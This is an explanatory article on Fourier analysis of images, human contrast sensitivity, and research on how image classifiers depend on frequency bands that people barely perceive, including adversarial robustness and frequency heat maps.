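# Why neural networks react to image and sound frequencies that people barely perceive

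## Images as sums of frequencies, and what the eye can see of them

Image classifiers are neural networks that take a grid of pixel values and return a label such as "dog" or "clock". An attacker can change a classifier's answer by adding a pattern to a photograph so faint that people barely notice it. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, describe such alterations as "visually inconsequential changes" that can greatly degrade a model's performance. Speech recognisers have a similar weakness to sounds that people cannot hear beneath louder ones. One family of explanations is that eyes and networks may make different use of the coarse and fine structure in a picture. Spatial frequency measures how fine that structure is, by the number of times a light-dark pattern repeats over a given distance. Low frequencies make up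 broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies make up texture and sharp edges.

### The Fourier transform of a picture

Any digital picture is a sum of gratings: patterns of parallel bars whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each grating the picture contains. For a square greyscale picture $X$ with $N$ pixels on a side, it is

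$$F[u,v]=\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1}X[x,y]\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}$$

Here $u$ counts the cycles that a grating completes across the width of the picture, and $v$ the cycles over its height. The exponential combines two gratings, a cosine and a sine, set a quarter of a cycle apart. The formula multiplies the picture by each grating, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products, which accumulate if the picture brightens and darkens in step with the grating and mostly cancel otherwise. The result is one complex number for each pair $(u,v)$. Its magnitude is the amplitude, or strength, of that grating, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the bars lie. The entry $F[0,0]$ is the sum of all the pixel values, so it is proportional to the mean brightness. An inverse transform adds the gratings back together and returns the original picture exactly. For colour pictures, researchers usually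 treat each colour channel separately.

A grating with $u$ cycles across and $v$ cycles down has an overall frequency of $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ cycles per image. Since pixel values are real numbers, each grating appears in the transform as two mirror-image points with equal amplitude and opposite phase. Plots of the spectrum usually put the lowest frequencies in the centre, so a point's distance from the centre shows how fine the grating is, and its direction shows how the bars are oriented.

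The pixel grid limits how high a frequency an image can contain. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one for the light half and one for the dark, so a row of $N$ pixels can represent at most $N/2$ cycles. This limit, called the Nyquist frequency, is 112 cycles per image for a picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers, and 16 for a picture 32 pixels wide.

A row of hard-edged black and white bars shows what the sum looks like. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, write such a square wave, with period $T$ and unit amplitude, as

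$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}+\frac13\sin\frac{2\pi\cdot 3x}{T}+\frac15\sin\frac{2\pi\cdot 5x}{T}+\dots\right)$$

The first term, the fundamental, has the same spacing as the bars and on its own shows them as soft, blurred bars. The other terms, the harmonics, are at odd multiples of the fundamental's frequency (three times, five times and so on). They get steadily weaker as the frequency rises, and they line up at the borders to make the edges sharp. If the fundamental is removed, the harmonics leave thin ripples that are strongest at the edges.

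Those two operations are low-pass and high-pass filtering. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) defines both by a width $B$. The low-pass filter arranges the spectrum with the lowest frequency in the middle, keeps a centred square $B$ entries wide, sets everything outside it to zero and transforms the result back into an image. The high-pass filter does the same with the highest frequency in the middle. On a 32-pixel picture, a low-pass filter with $B=15$ keeps gratings of up to 7 cycles in each direction, which is 225 of the 1,024 entries. For both filters, a larger $B$ removes fewer frequencies.

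Most everyday filters are less abrupt. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that blurring a picture, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, also removes fine detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, one of the strengths they use, halves the amplitude of a 224-pixel picture at about 17 cycles per image and weakens higher frequencies progressively more. A picture shrunk to 64 pixels cannot contain frequencies above 32 cycles per image.

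Frequencies are easier to compare by ratio than by difference. A doubling in frequency is called an octave, so the step from 4 to 8 cycles per image and the much wider step from 56 to 112 are both one octave.

### How natural images spread their energy

Photographs of the world are strongest at low spatial frequencies. In the usual approximation, given by Wolff and colleagues, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$ with spatial frequency $f$, and power, the square of amplitude, falls roughly as $1/f^2$. A typical component at 56 cycles per image therefore has about a fourteenth of the amplitude of one at 4 cycles, and about one two-hundredth of the power. Yin and colleagues found the same concentration at low frequencies when they averaged the spectra of the validation images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

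Under the $1/f$ law, each fine component of a natural image is very weak, but there are far more fine components than coarse ones, so together they still hold a meaningful share of the image's energy. In the plane of the spectrum, the frequencies between $f$ and $2f$ fill a ring whose area grows as $f^2$. The power per component falls as $1/f^2$, so the total power is the same in every octave. A 224-pixel picture spans nearly seven octaves between 1 and 112 cycles per image, so the top octave holds about a seventh of the energy (leaving aside mean brightness and the corners of the spectrum), spread over three quarters of the components.

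The energy of random pixel noise is spread evenly across the spectrum, so about three quarters of it falls in that top octave. Noise is therefore high-frequency compared with a photograph, and Yin and colleagues say they use "high" and "low" in this relative sense.

The statistics of natural scenes also matter for biological vision. Field (1987) argued in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* that the efficiency of an image-coding scheme can be judged only relative to the images it is likely to encode. The eye evolved among trees and rocks, so it need not be equally sensitive to every frequency, and it is in fact more sensitive to some than to others.

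### The contrast sensitivity function

To measure what the eye can detect, vision scientists show an observer a single grating on a uniform field and find the lowest contrast at which the bars are visible. Contrast is the difference between the brightest and darkest points, divided by twice the mean brightness. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so a sensitivity of 100 means that the observer can just detect a contrast of 1 per cent. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) gives the sensitivity at each spatial frequency. Frequency is measured here in cycles per degree of visual angle, because visibility depends on the pattern's size on the retina, not on the screen.

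Campbell and Robson credit Otto Schade with the first such measurement, in 1956. They displayed gratings on a cathode-ray tube and, as the only two subjects, adjusted the contrast until the pattern was barely detectable. With a bright screen (500 candelas per square metre) and a field two degrees wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell on both sides. The human CSF is thus band-pass, meaning that people detect middle frequencies best, very fine patterns poorly, and very broad, gentle gradations rather poorly. Cai and colleagues place the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on brightness and other conditions. The peak also varies from person to person. *Beauty and the beholder*, a study of visual preference, cites individual peaks from 2 to 6 cycles per degree.

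For black-and-white patterns, sensitivity falls at high frequencies because the optics of the eye blur fine detail before it reaches the retina. It falls at low frequencies because of lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells damp one another's responses. Cai and colleagues note that the low-frequency loss makes vision less dependent on the lighting, since illumination tends to vary gradually across a scene.

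The human sensitivity curve, however, varies with the pattern and the viewing conditions. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one model, *castleCSF*, to data from 18 studies and had to make sensitivity depend on brightness, flicker, colour, pattern size and the pattern's distance from the point of gaze. Dimming the display reduces sensitivity to fine patterns more than to coarse ones, which moves the peak towards lower frequencies. Campbell and Robson had seen the same shift when they reduced the brightness ten-thousandfold. They also found that widening the field from two degrees to ten raised sensitivity below about 3 cycles per degree, so part of the low-frequency loss in their first curve came from showing too few bars.

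Viewing time matters when comparing people with networks, because many experiments show pictures only briefly. Wolff and colleagues use human data from pictures shown for 200 milliseconds. They argue that at this duration the loss of sensitivity to low frequencies largely disappears, so the sensitivity curve looks more like a low-pass filter than a band-pass one. Fine patterns take longer to see. In *“Time to See” in Infantile Nystagmus*, a study of an involuntary eye-movement disorder, the control participants needed about 700 milliseconds to see gratings at the limit of their acuity.

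The Campbell-Robson chart, common in textbooks, shows a grating that gets finer from left to right and fainter from bottom to top. The bars seem to vanish along an arch-shaped border, but this arch is not the viewer's CSF. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) hoped that tracing the border could serve as a one-minute test of contrast sensitivity. In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity*, they had 170 people trace it and also measured their sensitivity properly. The tracing could not replace the measurement.

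### Too fine, or too faint

An observer detects an isolated grating when its contrast multiplied by the eye's sensitivity at its frequency reaches 1. A component of a picture can therefore fall below threshold because the eye is insensitive at that frequency or because the component has very little contrast. Fine detail in a photograph usually meets both conditions, so the two causes are easy to confuse.

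The strokes of small letters are full of high frequencies, but people read them easily because black print on white paper has close to the maximum contrast. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) is a poor guide to how patterns look once their contrast is above the detection threshold. Cai and colleagues describe an experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan in which gratings well above threshold appeared to have the same contrast whatever their spatial frequency, an effect called contrast constancy. People therefore miss fine patterns when they are faint but see high-contrast ones at roughly full strength.

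Yin and colleagues' high-pass filtered photographs illustrate the opposite case. They looked almost blank until the researchers rescaled the pixel values to unit variance, which made the patterns visible. Rescaling changes an image's contrast but not its frequencies, so the detail had been hidden by low contrast, at frequencies that a viewer could resolve.

People can often detect contrasts smaller than the rounding errors in an ordinary image file, which has only 256 grey levels. Cai and colleagues therefore had to modify the networks they tested to accept finer gradations, so that they could present patterns near the human threshold.

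Campbell and Robson tested how much frequency components too faint to be seen alone contribute to what people see. Their subjects switched between a square-wave grating and a sine-wave grating matched to its fundamental, and raised the contrast of both until they could tell them apart. They could do so just when the square wave's third harmonic reached the contrast at which it would have been visible alone. Below that contrast, the harmonics were present but did not change how the grating looked. At 8 cycles per degree, the contrast had to be about 40 times the grating's detection threshold before subjects could distinguish the square wave's hard-edged bars from the sine wave's soft ones. Campbell and Robson inferred that the visual system contains several detectors, each responding to a limited range of frequencies and working more or less independently.

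These results describe how well people detect patterns on a plain background, not which frequencies they use to recognise objects. In a real picture, a busy texture can also hide a pattern that would be visible on a grey field, an effect called masking. The CSF therefore gives only a reasonable first estimate of whether someone will notice a change to a photograph.

### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

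A grating of 50 cycles per image can look coarse to a person sitting close to it and be invisible to one sitting far away, but a network receives the same pixels in both cases. Any comparison between people and networks therefore has to assume a viewing distance, and many leave that assumption implicit.

The conversion itself is short. If a display presents $p$ pixels per degree of visual angle, a picture $N$ pixels wide spans $N/p$ degrees, and

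$$\text{cycles per degree}=\text{cycles per image}\times\frac{p}{N}$$

Cai and colleagues take 60 pixels per degree as typical of modern monitors. A 224-pixel picture then spans 3.7 degrees, roughly the region of sharpest vision. Its Nyquist limit of 112 cycles per image corresponds to 30 cycles per degree, and the peak of the CSF, at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, lies at about 7.5 to 15 cycles per image. The authors themselves call the choice of 60 arbitrary. Halving or doubling the viewing distance moves everything by an octave:

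| Pixels per degree | Width of a 224-pixel picture | Nyquist limit | Peak of the CSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (half the distance) | 7.5° | 15 cycles per degree | 15–30 cycles per image |
| 60 | 3.7° | 30 cycles per degree | 7.5–15 cycles per image |
| 120 (twice the distance) | 1.9° | 60 cycles per degree | 3.7–7.5 cycles per image |

The standard of 20/20 vision corresponds to resolving 30 cycles per degree, or 60 pixels per degree. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, directly measured the finest pattern people can resolve. They mounted a display on rails and slid it towards or away from 18 observers, which varies the resolution smoothly without digital resizing. For high-contrast black-and-white patterns at the centre of gaze, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree (47 cycles per degree), and some individuals reached 120 (60 cycles per degree). Ten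 degrees away from the centre, the average limit was 2.3 times lower.

At 60 pixels per degree, the average observer can see even the finest horizontal or vertical grating in a 224-pixel picture if its contrast is high enough. Most of the detail that people miss in such a picture is too faint rather than too fine. At twice the distance, the average observer cannot see anything above roughly 88 cycles per image, whatever its contrast.

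Enlarging an image also changes how well people can see its frequencies. If someone smoothly enlarges a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture until it, too, spans 3.7 degrees, its highest frequency, 16 cycles per image, falls at about 4.3 cycles per degree, near the peak of human sensitivity. The "high frequencies" that a network is reported to rely on in CIFAR-10 may therefore be patterns that a person looking at the enlarged picture would see better than almost anything else in it.

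### Perturbations, corruptions and the size of a change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, computed so that the model fails on $x+\delta$. "Small" usually means that some norm of $\delta$ stays below a chosen bound $\varepsilon$. Common choices are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Adversarial training uses such perturbations as a remedy. At each step it searches for a perturbation that raises the model's error $L$ on a training example with correct label $y$, and then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the error on the perturbed example:

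$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Common corruptions are image degradations, such as noise, blur, fog or reduced contrast, that are not computed to fool a particular model. The benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C test how well classifiers withstand them. CIFAR-10-C applies a range of corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Yin and colleagues treat a corruption as a function $C$ and take the Fourier transform of $C(X)-X$, the difference between the corrupted and original images. This lets them compare the frequencies in fog or noise with those in an adversarial perturbation.

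By Parseval's theorem, the squared $\ell_2$ norm of an image perturbation equals the sum of its squared Fourier amplitudes, up to a constant. Every frequency counts equally, so a bound on the norm limits the perturbation's total energy but not how that energy is distributed across frequencies. Two gratings with the same norm can therefore differ greatly in visibility. On a plain grey 224-pixel field viewed at 60 pixels per degree, a grating with 10 cycles per image has a frequency of 2.7 cycles per degree, near the peak of the CSF. A grating with 100 cycles per image has a frequency of 27 cycles per degree, just short of the limit for 20/20 vision, where only a high-contrast pattern is visible. An attack bounded by $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm may use either grating, even though the coarser one is much easier for a person to see.

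## What classifiers can learn from detail that people barely see

A faint, fine pattern can mislead a classifier only if the classifier responds to it. Training makes a network respond to whatever helps it predict the labels, including fine detail if that detail carries information about what a photograph shows. Yin and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks on photographs with most of the frequency spectrum removed.

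### Class information in nearly blank pictures

Researchers trained networks on ImageNet photographs that had been put through a severe high-pass or low-pass filter, then tested them on other photographs filtered in the same way. The low-pass pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, but the networks still labelled more than 30 per cent of them correctly. Accuracy exceeded 50 per cent on the high-pass pictures, which look almost blank until they are rescaled. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, so both low and high frequencies carry a good deal of information about what a picture shows.

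The two figures do not show which band is more useful, because each depends on how much the filter kept. Yin and colleagues report that accuracy fell much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones. They also trained a network on images passed through a milder low-pass filter, which kept frequencies up to 22 cycles per image in each direction, or about 4 per cent of the components. The network reached 70.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.2 per cent for one trained on unfiltered images. Most of the fine detail is therefore informative, but it adds little to what the lower frequencies already provide.

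*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found similar redundancy in a different task, identifying which of several large image collections a picture came from. The study trained networks on greyscale pictures filtered at a radius of 40 in the spectrum. Networks given only the high frequencies reached 79.2 per cent accuracy, and both they and networks given only the low frequencies came close to the accuracy on unfiltered pictures.

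All of these networks had only one band to learn from. An ordinary network trains on the whole spectrum and could use the coarse structure while ignoring the rest. A band can therefore contain a lot of useful information even if the network's frequency reliance on it, meaning how much its accuracy depends on that information, is low.

Still, there is some reason to expect networks to rely on invisible detail. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment that altered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that the position of a single pixel revealed the correct label. Networks trained on this version do poorly once that pixel is removed. Ordinary training rewards the use of any cue that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it.

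### Pictures that people still recognise

Researchers have to change the pictures after training to find out what an ordinary network uses. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) did this with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. They asked why these networks score well on new photographs but fail on slightly altered ones. They hypothesised that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, and that a network can score well by learning those instead of anything about the objects. To test this, they needed copies of the photographs that had different statistics but still showed objects a person would recognise.

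They made two such copies of CIFAR-10. The first was a low-pass version that kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles per image, about 37 per cent of the components. For the second, they drew a random mask that deleted each component with a probability of one in ten, and applied the same mask to every picture. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version in turn, and on all three combined, and measured its error on every version:

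| Trained on | Error on originals | Error on low-pass copies | Error on randomly masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass copies | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly masked copies | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on originals made more than four times as many errors when pictures lacked detail that people barely see. Part of this increase may come from the pictures being unfamiliar rather than from the missing detail. The random mask removed only a tenth of the components, scattered over all frequencies, but still doubled the same network's errors.

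However, unfamiliarity alone does not explain the second row. The network trained on low-pass copies was trained without fine detail, yet it did slightly better on the originals than on low-pass test images. It also came within about a percentage point of the network trained on originals. This suggests that fine detail is hardly needed to classify CIFAR-10 images, but that a network trained with it comes to depend on it anyway.

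Results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, showed the same pattern, but the effect was smaller. Jo and Bengio used a more severe filter, with a cut-off of 4.25 cycles per image, and the error rate of the network trained on the original images rose from 1.9 to 8.3 per cent. Adding layers hardly helped on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, a 92-layer network misclassified 25.8 per cent of the low-pass copies, only slightly more than the 200-layer network did.

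Jo and Bengio concluded that CNNs tend to learn surface regularities instead of higher-level abstractions, but their evidence for this broader claim is weaker. They printed sample pictures to show that people still recognise the objects, but did not test human observers. Training on all three versions together also cut the largest gap between test sets to 1.9 points. Jo and Bengio thought this network had probably learned only a superficial tolerance of the filters used in training, much as adversarial training protects against one kind of attack, but they did not test it on a new filter. They also warned against comparing the scores with human performance, because people have seen objects under a far wider range of lighting and viewpoints than any of these datasets contains.

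### When the high frequencies decide the label

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found pictures that a network seemed to label almost entirely by their high-frequency part. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer CNN, on CIFAR-10 and split each test picture into low- and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image. In all eight examples they print, the network correctly labels both the original and the high-frequency part, which a person can barely make out. It mislabels the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person.

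The researchers chose these eight pictures as illustrations, so they show that this can happen, but not how often. Jo and Bengio's network, tested with a similar cut-off, still labelled about 77 per cent of the low-pass copies correctly, which gives a rough idea of how often it happens. Wang and colleagues also tested object detection, where a network must locate and name the objects in a photograph, with similar results. A detector trained on ordinary photographs scored 35.6 per cent on the usual precision measure, 27.5 per cent when they kept only the low frequencies and 10.7 per cent when they kept only the high ones. In 1,684 pictures, however, it recognised some objects better after the fine detail was removed, for no reason that a human viewer could see.

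Wang and colleagues use the eight examples to argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Write a picture as $x=x_l+x_h$, its low-frequency and high-frequency parts, and assume that people perceive only $x_l$. A person then gives $x$ and $x_l$ the same label. Suppose that the network $f$ does not:

$$f(x)\neq f(x_l)$$

At least one of the network's two answers must be wrong. If the network is right about $x$, an attacker allowed to change the picture by slightly more than the distance between $x$ and $x_l$ can make it fail by deleting $x_h$. So the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that picture.

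The proof is valid but reveals little about frequency, because it works for any two pictures that people label the same and the network labels differently, however the pictures differ. Its assumption about human vision is also doubtful. In a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged as in the earlier example, the cut-off is about 3.2 cycles per degree, near the peak of human sensitivity, so the detail just above it is hard to see mainly because it is faint.

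### Learning coarse structure first

The same team asked which of the two bands a network learns first. Earlier work had shown that a network can memorise a training set even after researchers shuffle the labels, so that nothing in a picture predicts its label. Wang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another with shuffled ones, and tested both throughout training on low-pass copies of the training pictures.

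After a single pass through the data, the network with true labels correctly classified about 40 per cent of the copies that kept only frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. The network with shuffled labels needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy, and it barely learned to classify the coarsest copies. The paper's explanation is that a network relies more on low frequencies when they predict the label, but uses both bands equally when it has to memorise individual pictures.

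They suggest that the preference comes from the data, because people chose and labelled the pictures, so the labels follow what people see. To test this, they trained networks on one frequency band alone and measured their accuracy on unfiltered test pictures. Networks trained on low frequencies reached 62 per cent with a cut-off of 4 cycles per image and 77 per cent with a cut-off of 16. Networks trained on high frequencies reached 20 per cent with the lowest cut-off and between 9 and 13 per cent with the others, where guessing would give 10 per cent. All these networks had learned to classify more than 93 per cent of their own training pictures correctly.

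This result is compatible with that of Yin and colleagues, whose high-pass networks exceeded 50 per cent accuracy on the much harder ImageNet, because the tests differed. Yin and colleagues tested their networks on pictures filtered in the same way as the training pictures, while these networks were tested on full pictures, which contain strong coarse structure that was absent from training. Their failure shows that what they learned does not carry over to full pictures, but the high frequencies may still contain class information.

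Common training techniques can also change how much fine detail a network picks up. Wang and colleagues found that a network trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, was about as accurate as one trained the ordinary way but responded much more to high frequencies. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, made the network pick up more from both low and high frequencies.

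They suggest that batch normalisation helps networks learn from fine detail. Such detail has a small amplitude in a photograph, so a network may be slow to learn from it, and rescaling makes weak and strong signals more similar in size. If this is right, batch normalisation should help less when the fine detail is missing. They found that it did not always improve accuracy for networks trained on low-pass filtered pictures, and that it helped less the lower the cut-off.

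### The frequency of a function and the frequency of a picture

Wang and colleagues mention a rival explanation for why networks learn coarse structure first, which is that they tend to learn simple functions. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) gave that tendency its usual name. Spectral bias means that a network in training fits the low-frequency part of its target function before the high-frequency part. Frequency here is a property of the function the network computes, not of the picture it receives.

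Their simplest experiment has no pictures in it. The network receives a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 and has to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves,

$$\lambda(z)=\sum_i A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i)$$

with frequencies $k_i$ of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. They trained a six-layer network on 200 evenly spaced values of $z$ and tracked how much of each wave it had reproduced. It learned the slow waves first. This held even when they made the fastest wave ten times as strong as the slowest. After training, they nudged all the network's parameters in random directions, and the fast waves deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones. Rahaman and colleagues infer that a network can represent fast variation only if many parameters are finely tuned to one another.

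One proposed reason that networks learn low frequencies before high ones is that training changes the parameters in small steps, and a step has less effect on the network's output at higher frequencies. For networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive signals on and set negative ones to zero, the error at frequency $k$ can shrink at a rate of at most order $k^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ lies between 1 and the number of inputs, depending on the direction in which the function varies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) concludes that a network will fit its data with a low-frequency function if it can, rather than overfit with a more complicated one.

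An image classifier is a function too, but its input is a whole picture. A picture with $n$ pixel values is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and changing the picture moves the point. The function has a high frequency if its output swings back and forth as the point moves a short way. A high spatial frequency, by contrast, is fine detail within a single picture. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) calls the first response frequency and the second input frequency, and notes claims in the literature that networks learn low frequencies before high ones in both senses.

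A classifier can be a low-frequency function of the picture while using only the picture's high frequencies, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a classifier might multiply a picture, pixel by pixel, by a very fine grating and add up the products. Its output is a linear function of the picture, as smooth as a function can be without being constant, but it depends only on fine detail. A classifier whose output flips between "cat" and "dog" with every slight increase in mean brightness is a very high-frequency function, although it uses only the lowest frequency in the picture. Networks with a spectral bias can therefore still rely on fine detail, so such reliance is not evidence against the bias.

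Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured how the two interact in real classifiers. They corrupted the training labels by an amount that oscillates with the picture:

$$S(X)=\alpha\big(1+\sin(2\pi f\langle X,V\rangle)\big)$$

The researchers spread a share $S(X)$ of each label's probability evenly over all the classes. The number $f$ sets the function's frequency, and $V$ is an image-sized pattern, such as a grating, that sets the direction in which the picture must change for the label to oscillate. The researchers can vary the two kinds of frequency separately and see which oscillations a network learns.

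In a simpler version, where the oscillation followed the picture's overall magnitude, CIFAR-10 networks learned slow oscillations almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data. So spectral bias occurs in modern classifiers. When the researchers also varied the direction of the oscillation, networks most readily learned functions of the low spatial frequencies that are common in natural images. CIFAR-10 networks therefore show both preferences, but the preference for low spatial frequencies does not follow from the preference for slow oscillations.

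Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also gradually blended one test picture into another and recorded how the network's output changed. As training went on, the output changed more smoothly between pictures of the same class and more abruptly between pictures of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks. A good classifier's output therefore has to change quickly between classes, so the classifier is not simply a low-frequency function.

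"Frequency" sometimes has a third meaning, the spectrum of the kernels. In *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) tracked the first-layer kernels of a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. Their high-frequency energy grew to about 5.5 times its starting value, but only to 2.4 times with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Lu presents this as spectral bias in a practical network, but the link is loose because a kernel's spectrum determines which spatial frequencies one layer passes on, not how fast the whole network's output varies. The spectrum of a three-by-three kernel also has only three distinct distances from its centre, so "high frequency" is a coarse category here.

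### Shortcuts at either end of the spectrum

People often summarize the results on invisible detail by saying that CNNs have a high-frequency bias, as in the title of Abello, Hirata and Wang's 2021 paper, *Dissecting the high-frequency bias in convolutional neural networks*. Later work on shortcuts is hard to reconcile with a general bias toward high frequencies. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere, like the giveaway pixel in MNIST.

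*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) describes an experiment that used Jo and Bengio's filters to create a shortcut. In the training images, one filter was applied to the digits 0 to 4 and another to the digits 5 to 9, so a network could tell the two groups apart without using their shapes. The test digits received a third treatment. In the hardest version of the experiment, a training method designed to discard such surface cues had a clear advantage.

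Natural data also contain frequency shortcuts, which can lie in any band. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) found that a network may rely on low or high frequencies, and on textures or shapes. The shortcuts carried over to other datasets, and using larger networks or training on altered copies of the pictures (data augmentation) did not fully remove them.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, provide the clearest case of networks that rely too much on coarse structure. They point out that most frequency studies use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where an object's shape largely determines its class. They studied tasks where texture matters most, such as classifying fabrics, ground surfaces and microscope images of bowel tissue, or telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. They split each picture into frequency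 components with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and removed the lowest components from both the training and test pictures. Then they trained a network from scratch, and repeated this with more components removed each time.

Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose in all the texture tasks, by up to 10 per cent. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, improved from 84 to 88 per cent on the tissue images. Filtering cannot add information, so the networks trained on full pictures had received the same fine detail but failed to make good use of it. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.6 per cent, not much more than the variation between repeated runs.

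The team also tested ordinarily trained networks on pictures with one component removed at a time. In the texture tasks, most of the accuracy depended on the lowest few components. For ground surfaces, the lowest one alone contributed 28 per cent, and 47 per cent after the team shrank the pictures from 224 to 56 pixels across. Şirin and colleagues think these components mostly hold shading, background and camera effects, which networks learn quickly because they are few and simple, while the more useful fine detail consists of many weak features.

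The gain may have a second cause. The team rescaled each filtered dataset using its own mean and standard deviation, which amplified the fine detail once the strong coarse components were gone. If networks learn slowly from weak signals, as Wang and colleagues proposed for batch normalisation, this amplification alone could account for some of the improvement.

Removing low frequencies also helped on altered pictures. Fog lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks on texture tasks by as much as 70 per cent, and filtering raised accuracy under fog by up to 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure overstates how much better the networks had learned, because fog lies mostly at low frequencies and the filter, applied after the fog, removes part of it. A test using photographs of everyday objects against different backgrounds, such as grass, rock or water, avoids this problem. When networks were trained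 on some backgrounds and tested on others, removing the low frequencies raised accuracy by 8 per cent in one split and 4 per cent in another.

Removing low frequencies from images of ground surfaces affected large pretrained models differently. It improved the accuracy of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, by up to 1.5 per cent, and at first made little difference to its larger successor, DINOv3. It sharply reduced the accuracy of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. Şirin and colleagues suspect that captions encourage reliance on coarse structure because captions tend to describe objects in broad terms.

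## How frequency sensitivity is measured, and how the measurements mislead

Researchers study a network's use of frequency in two broad ways. They measure frequency reliance by removing a band of frequencies from the pictures and seeing how far accuracy falls. They measure frequency sensitivity by disturbing one band, without removing any, and seeing how much the network's output or error changes. The two measures can disagree, and seemingly minor technical settings can change the result of either.

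### Filtering the test pictures

The simplest method is to apply a low-pass or high-pass filter to labelled test images and measure a trained network's accuracy on the results. Repeating this at different cut-offs gives a curve of accuracy against cut-off frequency, which shows how accurate the network remains without the frequencies above or below each cut-off.

It is harder to give each band its share of the credit, because different bands can carry the same information. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, add the bands one after another, starting with the lowest. They define the contribution of the middle band $m$ as the accuracy gained when it joins the low band $l$:

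$$\text{AccContr}(m)=\text{Acc}\big(f(x^{l+m})\big)-\text{Acc}\big(f(x^{l})\big)$$

Here $x^{l+m}$ is the picture with only its low and middle frequencies. If either the low or the high frequencies alone are enough to identify a picture, this procedure assigns all the importance to the low band and none to the high band. Abello, Hirata and Wang instead removed individual components from the complete picture. In the same case, their method makes neither band seem to matter, because the other is still there.

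### Adding one grating at a time

A Fourier heat map is a plot of a model's error when one sinusoidal pattern at a time is added to its inputs. Yin and colleagues start from a picture $U_{i,j}$ that contains a single grating, scaled so that its $\ell_2$ norm is 1. Its transform is zero everywhere except at the point $(i,j)$ and its mirror image. They add it to a test picture $X$:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

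The number $v$ sets the norm of the added pattern, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$; changing its sign swaps the light and dark bars. The researcher perturbs each colour channel independently, so the bars can be coloured. For each grating, the researcher adds it to many test pictures, records the error rate and colours the point $(i,j)$ to show that rate. The coarse gratings are in the centre, as in most plots of a spectrum.

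A map for 32-by-32-pixel pictures has 1,024 points. Yin and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test pictures. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training with mixtures of altered pictures, used the whole test set for every point. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) introduced a similar map at about the same time as Yin and colleagues, but plotted the share of pictures on which the grating fooled the network. Its maps also have the high frequencies in the centre, where Yin and colleagues put the low ones.

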